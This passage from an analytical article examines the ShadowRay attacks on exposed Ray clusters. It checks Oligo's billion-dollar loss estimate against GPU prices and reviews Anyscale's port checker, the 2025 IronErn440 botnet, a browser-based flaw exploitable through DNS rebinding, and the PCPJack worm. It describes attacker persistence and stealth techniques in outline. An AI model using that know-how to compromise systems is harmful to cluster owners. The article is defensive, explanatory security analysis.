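Honest miners pay for hardware and electricity, which can cost more than the coins are worth. An intruder on someone else's cluster pays for neither, so they can profit from mining that would lose the owner money.

A single machine might run for years without winning, so miners join a mining pool, which combines their guesses and shares the winnings in proportion to each miner's work. 2Miners' *Zephyr Mining Pool*, for example, charges a 1% fee and pays out every two hours. Frequent payments suit an intruder, who could lose access to a machine at any time.

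### Which processors did the miners use?

Oligo found three kinds of miner on the clusters: XMRig, NBMiner, and a miner written in Java for a currency called Zephyr. XMRig sometimes ran only in memory. Some of the miners use GPUs and others use CPUs.

XMRig can mine on CPUs without additions, but needs a separate plugin to use GPUs from NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips. It is best known for mining the cryptocurrency Monero, whose hash function, RandomX, favours CPUs over GPUs by design. According to Nanopool's *Coin information*, Zephyr uses RandomX too, so the Java miner probably also ran on CPUs.

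NBMiner is the only miner that clearly points to GPU use. NBMiner's *GPU Miner for ETH* lists the GPU models and memory the program needs for each currency, but doesn't include Monero or Zephyr. The newest NVIDIA chips it lists are at least a generation older than the H100, the GPU in the Amazon machine whose price Oligo appears to have used. NBMiner may not have worked on an H100, though the attackers could have used other software.

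Oligo wrote that most nodes had GPUs and that attackers were using the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. It may have seen this directly, but finding XMRig or a Zephyr miner on a machine does not show that the GPUs were used. The miner could have run only on the CPUs and left the GPUs, the most expensive part of the machine, untouched.

### What a rank of 148th means

Oligo traced one miner's command to an account on a Zephyr pool, where the account ranked 148th out of 3,216 miners, in the top 4.6%.

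The rank shows that 147 accounts were ahead, but not how much any of them earned. A miner's income from a pool depends on their share of the work, and a few large miners may do most of the work. If the other members were mainly people with one home computer each, a handful of servers could have been enough to reach 148th place.

A high rank in a mining pool can be worth little if the pool has little money to share. An undated snapshot of the 2Miners pool shows 432 miners sharing $43 over 24 hours, an average of ten cents each. That pool had about 3.4% of the computing power then mining Zephyr worldwide, so if its payments were typical, all Zephyr miners together were earning about $1,300 a day. Zephyr's price may have been much higher in early 2024, so this is not an estimate of the attackers' income.

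The number of victims can't be worked out from the rank either, because an account can receive payments from one large cluster or hundreds of small ones, and from machines unrelated to Ray. The attackers may also have had accounts on other pools. NBMiner could not mine Zephyr, so its earnings would have gone elsewhere. The one account Oligo traced therefore shows earnings in Zephyr, a currency that favours CPUs, while the billion-dollar estimate is based on GPU prices.

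### Testing the billion-dollar estimate

Oligo wrote that the cost of a GPU machine on Amazon's cloud "can reach" $858,480 a year. That is exactly $98 an hour for 365 days. Oligo did not name the machine, but CloudOptimo's *EC2 Instance Type* lists Amazon's p5.48xlarge at $98.32 an hour in August 2024. According to AWS, this machine contains eight H100s. Oligo was therefore quoting a price from the top of the range.

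At $858,480 per machine per year, a billion dollars would pay for about 1,165 machines for a year, or about 2,000 for seven months. If those 2,000 machines were spread over 200 to 500 clusters, each cluster would have four to ten, which is plausible. It is much less plausible that all of them were top-end machines.

Oligo used a much cheaper GPU, the A6000, to illustrate its report. Lambda's *Train & fine-tune models on a GPU cloud built for AI workloads*, a price list from one of the cloud providers Oligo found connected to compromised clusters, lists a machine with four A6000s at $3.20 an hour. Lambda's *The fastest access to enterprise-grade cloud GPUs*, from around the time of Oligo's report, lists the same prices. The table repeats the calculation with Lambda's prices.

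| Machine | Price per hour | Price per year | Cost of 1,165 machine-years | Machines needed to reach $1 billion in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, at the price Oligo cited | $98.00 | $858,480 | $1 billion | 2,000 |
| Eight H100s, Lambda | $27.92 | $244,579 | $285 million | 7,000 |
| Four A6000s, Lambda | $3.20 | $28,032 | $33 million | 61,000 |

Even for machines with the same eight GPUs, the total falls by more than two-thirds when a cheaper cloud provider's prices are used. Large customers could pay even less. Lambda charged $1.89 an hour per H100, or about $15 for eight, on a three-year contract for at least 64. Oligo noted that many of the GPUs were out of stock, so some buyers may have had to pay more than Lambda's listed prices, but an A6000 would still be worth less than an H100.

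Larger clusters could bring the total back up. Lumelsky's "hundreds to thousands of servers" per cluster could mean 20,000 machines or more. At an average of $50,000 a year each, or $5.71 an hour, 20,000 machines would cost a billion dollars. That is a realistic price for a machine with several good GPUs, so the estimate is not impossible. But Oligo's report refers only to "thousands" of compromised servers and does not specify how many had GPUs or which models they were.

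A later example suggests that the average may have been far lower. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz priced a compromised cluster of more than a thousand nodes at $3 million to $4 million a year. That is at most about $4,000 per node, less than the annual price of the cheapest GPU machine on Lambda's list, so most of the nodes probably had no GPU. At that price, 20,000 machines would cost $80 million a year. However, one cluster from a later campaign may not be typical of those in 2024.

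The estimate also depends on the rental period, which Oligo did not specify. If a billion dollars was the price of renting the machines for a year, the attackers would have had to control all of them for a year to take that much computing time. The first miner Oligo noticed dated from 34 days before the report. Even if the attackers had used every machine for those 34 days, the computing time would have been worth $93 million at the same rate.

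Anyone repeating Oligo's calculation today would also get a lower figure, because AWS cut the on-demand price of its H100 machines by 44% in June 2025.

### Hardware, computing time, bills and income

Oligo's phrase "machines and compute power" combines the value of the equipment with the value of the time spent using it. The victims' losses and the attackers' profits are two other, separate amounts.

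| Amount | What it measures | What is public about the 2024 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the hardware | The cost of buying the machines | Some GPU models, but no inventory |
| Rental price of the time | The cost of renting the same machines for the hours the attackers used them | The price of one top-end machine, but not the number of machines or hours |
| Victims' extra bills | What the owners paid because of the attack that they would not have paid otherwise | Nothing |
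| Attackers' income | What they received for the coins they mined | One account's rank on one pool |

The purchase price of the hardware greatly overstates the loss from a short intrusion, because owners regained full use of their machines once they removed the attackers.

Suppose a university laboratory pays $2,304 to rent Lambda's machine with four A6000s for 30 days, and an intruder uses half of its capacity for mining throughout. The stolen computing time would rent for $1,152. If the laboratory did not need that capacity, its bill stays the same. If its training program needed the whole machine, the work takes another 15 days, which adds $1,152 to the bill. The laboratory could lose more if it misses a deadline, or if the intruder's jobs cause the autoscaler to rent extra machines. Victims that own their hardware would pay for extra electricity instead.

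The attackers probably earned much less than the rental price of the computing time they used, even if that price was as high as a billion dollars. If a rented machine could reliably mine more than it cost, people would rent machines to mine, and the competition would reduce everyone's share of the coins. Machines built for AI are especially poor value for mining a currency designed to favour ordinary CPUs.

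### How the estimate became a cost to users

Oligo wrote cautiously of machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" and whose value "can be estimated" at almost a billion dollars. VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads* kept the uncertainty but rounded the figure up to $1 billion. The Record dropped the "might" and reported the value of the "compromised machines and compute power".

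In September 2024, a summary for MITRE by Colter and colleagues changed what Oligo's estimate measured. It put the "user cost to pay for hijacked machines and compute time" at almost $1 billion, without offering a new calculation. This implies that victims faced bills of that size, but Oligo had reported no bills. Many victims would have been paying for their machines anyway, and Oligo's figure included machines that attackers might have compromised as well as those they were known to have used.

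### Which records would give a real figure?

Oligo could let others check its estimate, without naming victims, by publishing the number of clusters it counted, the number and type of machines in each, the prices it applied and the period it assumed. Oligo may already have much of this data, since Ray's dashboard lists a cluster's nodes. Lumelsky and Elbaz published a hardware breakdown of the large cluster they found in 2025.

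To measure the stolen computing time, investigators would need records of how heavily and how long the miners used each CPU and GPU. They could then value that time at the price the owner paid. To estimate the extra cost, owners could compare their cloud bills from before and during the intrusion, adjusting for changes in their own work and any refunds from the provider.

The attackers' income is harder to trace from public records because Monero and Zephyr are designed to keep payments private. With the mining pools' own records, investigators could see how many coins each account received and when, then convert each payment to dollars at that day's price. They would still need to match the mining to particular Ray clusters.

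## What was done after the report, and did the attacks stop?

Attackers were still breaking into Ray clusters through the open Jobs API in November 2025, 20 months after Oligo Security's report. By then, Oligo had warned some of the victims and Anyscale had released a tool for finding exposed clusters, but Ray still accepted jobs without authentication by default.

### Warnings and a port checker

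Oligo could warn only the owners it identified. It privately notified numerous companies, but did not publish how many it contacted or how many acted. Other owners had to learn about the attacks from the news.

On 27 March 2024, the day after Oligo's report, Anyscale released a port checker, which tests whether outsiders can connect to a cluster. The owner runs a small script on the head node. It collects the list of ports Ray is using and sends it to an Anyscale server, which tries to connect to each port at the address the list came from. The script prints "OK" if every attempt fails; otherwise it prints "WARNING" and lists the open ports. It works with every version of Ray. Anyscale suggested also running it on each worker node for a more thorough check.

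An "OK" can be wrong because Anyscale's server tries only the ports that Ray uses. For example, a laboratory's router might forward outside connections from port 9000 to port 8265 on the head node. Anyscale's server tries port 8265 at the router's address and gets no answer, so the script prints "OK", but anyone who connects to port 9000 can still reach the Jobs API. Anyscale warned about this kind of forwarding.

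The result also depends on where the test comes from. If a firewall admitted a whole university but blocked Anyscale's server, the test would return "OK" even though thousands of people could submit jobs to the cluster. Anyscale also published the server's code, so owners could run the test from other parts of their network.

A "WARNING" from the checker means only that something answered on the port. The checker does not identify the program or try to submit a job, so the answer may come from a proxy that asks for a password before passing requests to Ray, or from another machine that shares the same public address. A false warning wastes some of the owner's time but is less serious than a false "OK", which could leave a cluster open for months.

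The checker does not add a password to Ray or close any ports, and it cannot detect whether someone has already broken in. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found attackers changing the firewall rules on compromised machines to keep rivals out. If those rules also blocked Anyscale's server, even a cluster under an intruder's control would pass the test.

### Getting the intruder out

Closing the port stops outsiders from submitting new jobs, but it does not remove anything an intruder has installed. A reverse shell may also keep working, because the compromised machine opened that connection itself.

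Oligo's 2024 report did not describe attackers keeping access to the clusters, but owners could not rule that out from the job history alone. The attackers in the 2025 campaign set up several ways to regain access, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz.

| What the 2025 attackers added | How it helped them keep the machine |
|---|---|
| A scheduled task | Every 15 minutes, it downloaded and ran the attackers' latest script |
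| System services with harmless-looking names, such as "dns-filter" | They could restart the miner when the machine restarted |
| Commands in a settings file | They ran whenever a user opened a command line |
| An SSH key on the list accepted for root | The attackers could log in without going through Ray |

If an administrator deleted the miner but missed the scheduled task, the miner could be running again 15 minutes later. The attackers also disguised their programs by giving one miner a name that looked like a version of Python and another process the name of a routine part of Linux. Security software could miss the malware too. Of the 65 products on VirusTotal that checked a miner from the campaign's second phase, 28 flagged it.

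It is safer to delete the machines and build new ones from a clean template. This applies to every node, because the 2025 attackers used Ray's scheduler to run their script on each machine in the cluster. Shared storage remains after the machines are deleted, so the owner has to check it separately for altered programs and models.

Owners also had to replace every exposed secret. They should cancel the old ones immediately but put the replacements only on rebuilt machines.

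Neither company's public advice covered all of this. Anyscale's announcement of the checker was about finding open ports. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz listed file names and network addresses that owners could search for, but the steps they recommended were preventive, such as adding firewall rules and putting a proxy in front of the dashboard.

### The campaign of 2025

On 18 November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that attackers calling themselves IronErn440 were using the open Jobs API to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. They described the attackers as "entirely new threat actors" who used different techniques from the 2024 attackers. It is hard to verify that they were new, because nobody had publicly identified the earlier attackers.

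The new group kept its scripts on GitLab, a site where developers store and share code. A scheduled task on each infected machine fetched the current version, so the attackers could update many machines by editing one file. GitLab removed the account on 5 November after Oligo reported it. Five days later the attackers were using GitHub. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours. Removing an account could cut infected machines off from updates, but it left their Ray ports open.

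The attackers also used compromised clusters to scan the internet for Ray dashboards and send each one a test job. If the job ran, the new machine contacted the attackers, who then sent it the full set of scripts. That machine then began scanning for more victims.

Lumelsky and Elbaz call this a self-propagating worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. But in the sequence they describe, the infected clusters did not spread the infection entirely by themselves, because the attackers received the callback and sent the main scripts. The attackers' systems may have done this automatically, as the researchers believed.

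When a script failed, the attackers could read the error messages in Ray's job logs and correct their next attempt. Some scripts checked how many processors a cluster had and used 60% of them, presumably so the owner's work would continue and the theft would be less obvious. Lumelsky and Elbaz thought an AI language model had written much of the code, because the code contained detailed explanatory comments and needless messages. This is plausible, but people write such code too.

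Besides mining, the attackers used the hijacked machines to run sockstress, a tool that tries to disable a website by tying up its connections. They aimed it at port 3333, which mining pools often use, so they may have been attacking competitors. Their own mining account rose to first place among more than 100 on one pool. Lumelsky and Elbaz did not publish how many clusters the group had compromised or how much it had earned.

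### What the figure of 230,000 counts

Lumelsky and Elbaz also reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. They wrote that only "a portion" of these were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, and that some were honeypots, but they did not estimate either number.

The growth since 2024 is also unclear, because Oligo's "few thousand" servers for that year do not fit a caption describing a tenfold increase. The accompanying chart uses data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, but it starts in April 2024, after Oligo's original research, so it does not show how many servers were exposed at the time of that research.

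The 2024 counts of a few hundred addresses are also a poor starting point, because they may not count the same thing. ShadowRay's fame also gave researchers a reason to set up more honeypots. The number of exposed clusters probably grew, but these figures are not good enough to show by how much.

### Ray adds a token, switched off

Ray 2.52.0 added token authentication in November 2025, about two years after Anyscale promised authentication. When an owner turns it on, Ray accepts requests only from programs that send the cluster's token.

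The feature was off by default in that release, according to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), so an owner who upgraded without changing any settings still had an open Jobs API. Even when the feature is on, the token does little against an intruder who is already running commands on the cluster. The intruder may be able to read the token there, so it also needs to be replaced after a break-in.

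The same release fixed CVE-2025-62593, a different flaw that also depended on the missing authentication. It affected people who ran Ray on their own computers, even if the dashboard accepted connections only from the same machine. A browser on that machine could still connect to the dashboard, so an attacker could try to submit a job through the browser when the user visited a malicious website.

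Ray defended against this by refusing job submissions that carried a browser label beginning with "Mozilla". All common browsers attach such a label to their requests, but Firefox and Safari let a web page's script change it. Chrome did not, because of a bug in how it followed the web standard.

The attacker also had to get past the browser's rules about which sites a page may communicate with, which they could do with DNS rebinding. The malicious page loads from a domain the attacker controls, and the attacker then changes the domain's DNS record to point to the developer's own machine. Because the domain name is still the same, the browser treats Ray as part of the original website and lets the page send it a job.

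According to the advisory, an attacker could use the same trick to reach other Ray clusters on a company's private network. A firewall that blocks incoming connections would not stop the attack, because the request comes from an employee's browser inside the network. NVD's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) classifies the flaw partly as cross-site request forgery, in which a website makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor did not intend.

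### Attempts to use the browser flaw

The operators of a botnet called RondoDox tried to use the new flaw almost immediately. *RondoDox Botnet*, Godinho's report for the security company Bitsight, dates the first attempt on Bitsight's honeypots to 24 November 2025, after demonstration code was public but two days before the CVE entry appeared.

But the operators mistakenly gave their requests a label beginning with "Mozilla", so Ray's old defence would have rejected them. They also sent the requests directly to internet-facing machines, where they did not need a browser trick. With a different label, a request to an exposed cluster would have been an ordinary job submission of the kind used in ShadowRay. In early January 2026, RondoDox cut the number of flaws it was trying to exploit from around 40 to two, neither in Ray.

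On 17 August 2026, the US agency CISA added the browser flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop running it. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) links to the catalogue entry. The listing means CISA has evidence that attackers exploited the flaw, but it does not show how many machines they compromised. The RondoDox attempts do not help establish that number, since they would have failed.

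SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes the browser flaw only as a critical vulnerability in Ray, so readers could easily confuse it with ShadowRay. The difference matters for anyone following CISA's order, because updating to Ray 2.52.0 fixed the browser flaw but left the ShadowRay flaw open unless the owner also turned on the token.

### A worm that wants credentials

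Another group wrote a worm that could enter Ray clusters the same way the ShadowRay attackers did. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, found the worm's code on 28 April 2026 and described it in *PCPJack*. The worm searches for several kinds of exposed software, including Ray on port 8265. When it finds a Ray cluster, it submits a job that collects credentials and installs the worm. It also deletes the tools of a rival group, TeamPCP. It does not install a cryptominer, and SentinelLABS thinks its operators make money from the stolen credentials through fraud, spam, extortion or resale. This description is based on what the code was built to do, and SentinelLABS does not say how many Ray clusters the worm infected.

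PCPJack also threatens clusters that are not exposed to the internet. After infecting one machine, it scans the local network for others, including those running Ray. An unrelated, out-of-date web server could therefore let it compromise a company's Ray cluster even if the Ray dashboard is behind a firewall.

### Did the 2024 response work?

Public warnings and an optional checker were not enough to stop the attacks. Both depended on owners knowing they were running Ray, hearing about the flaw and acting on it. In 2025, attackers could still use the original method, even on up-to-date versions of Ray.

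The clusters compromised in 2025 may have belonged to organisations Oligo had not warned, or may not have existed in March 2024, so the 2025 attacks do not show that the companies it warned ignored the warning. Oligo could have tested this by checking how many of the roughly 500 addresses it had found were still open after a month and after a year, but it has published no such follow-up. It would also have needed to check that each address still belonged to the same owner, because cloud addresses change hands.

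Nobody can say how many more clusters attackers would have entered without the warnings. Publicity may also have helped some attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz recognised ShadowRay demonstration code from the internet in the 2025 attacks. But ways to exploit the flaw had been public since November 2023, so keeping quiet in March 2024 would have hidden little from attackers and left victims unaware.

Requiring a token would probably have prevented many of the later break-ins, because the attackers depended on Ray accepting jobs without checking who sent them. It would not have prevented all of them, because some owners would have turned off the requirement or leaked the token. Anyscale's advice to secure the surrounding network was sound against attackers coming directly from the internet, but less adequate against PCPJack and attacks using the browser flaw, which could both reach Ray from inside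 that network.
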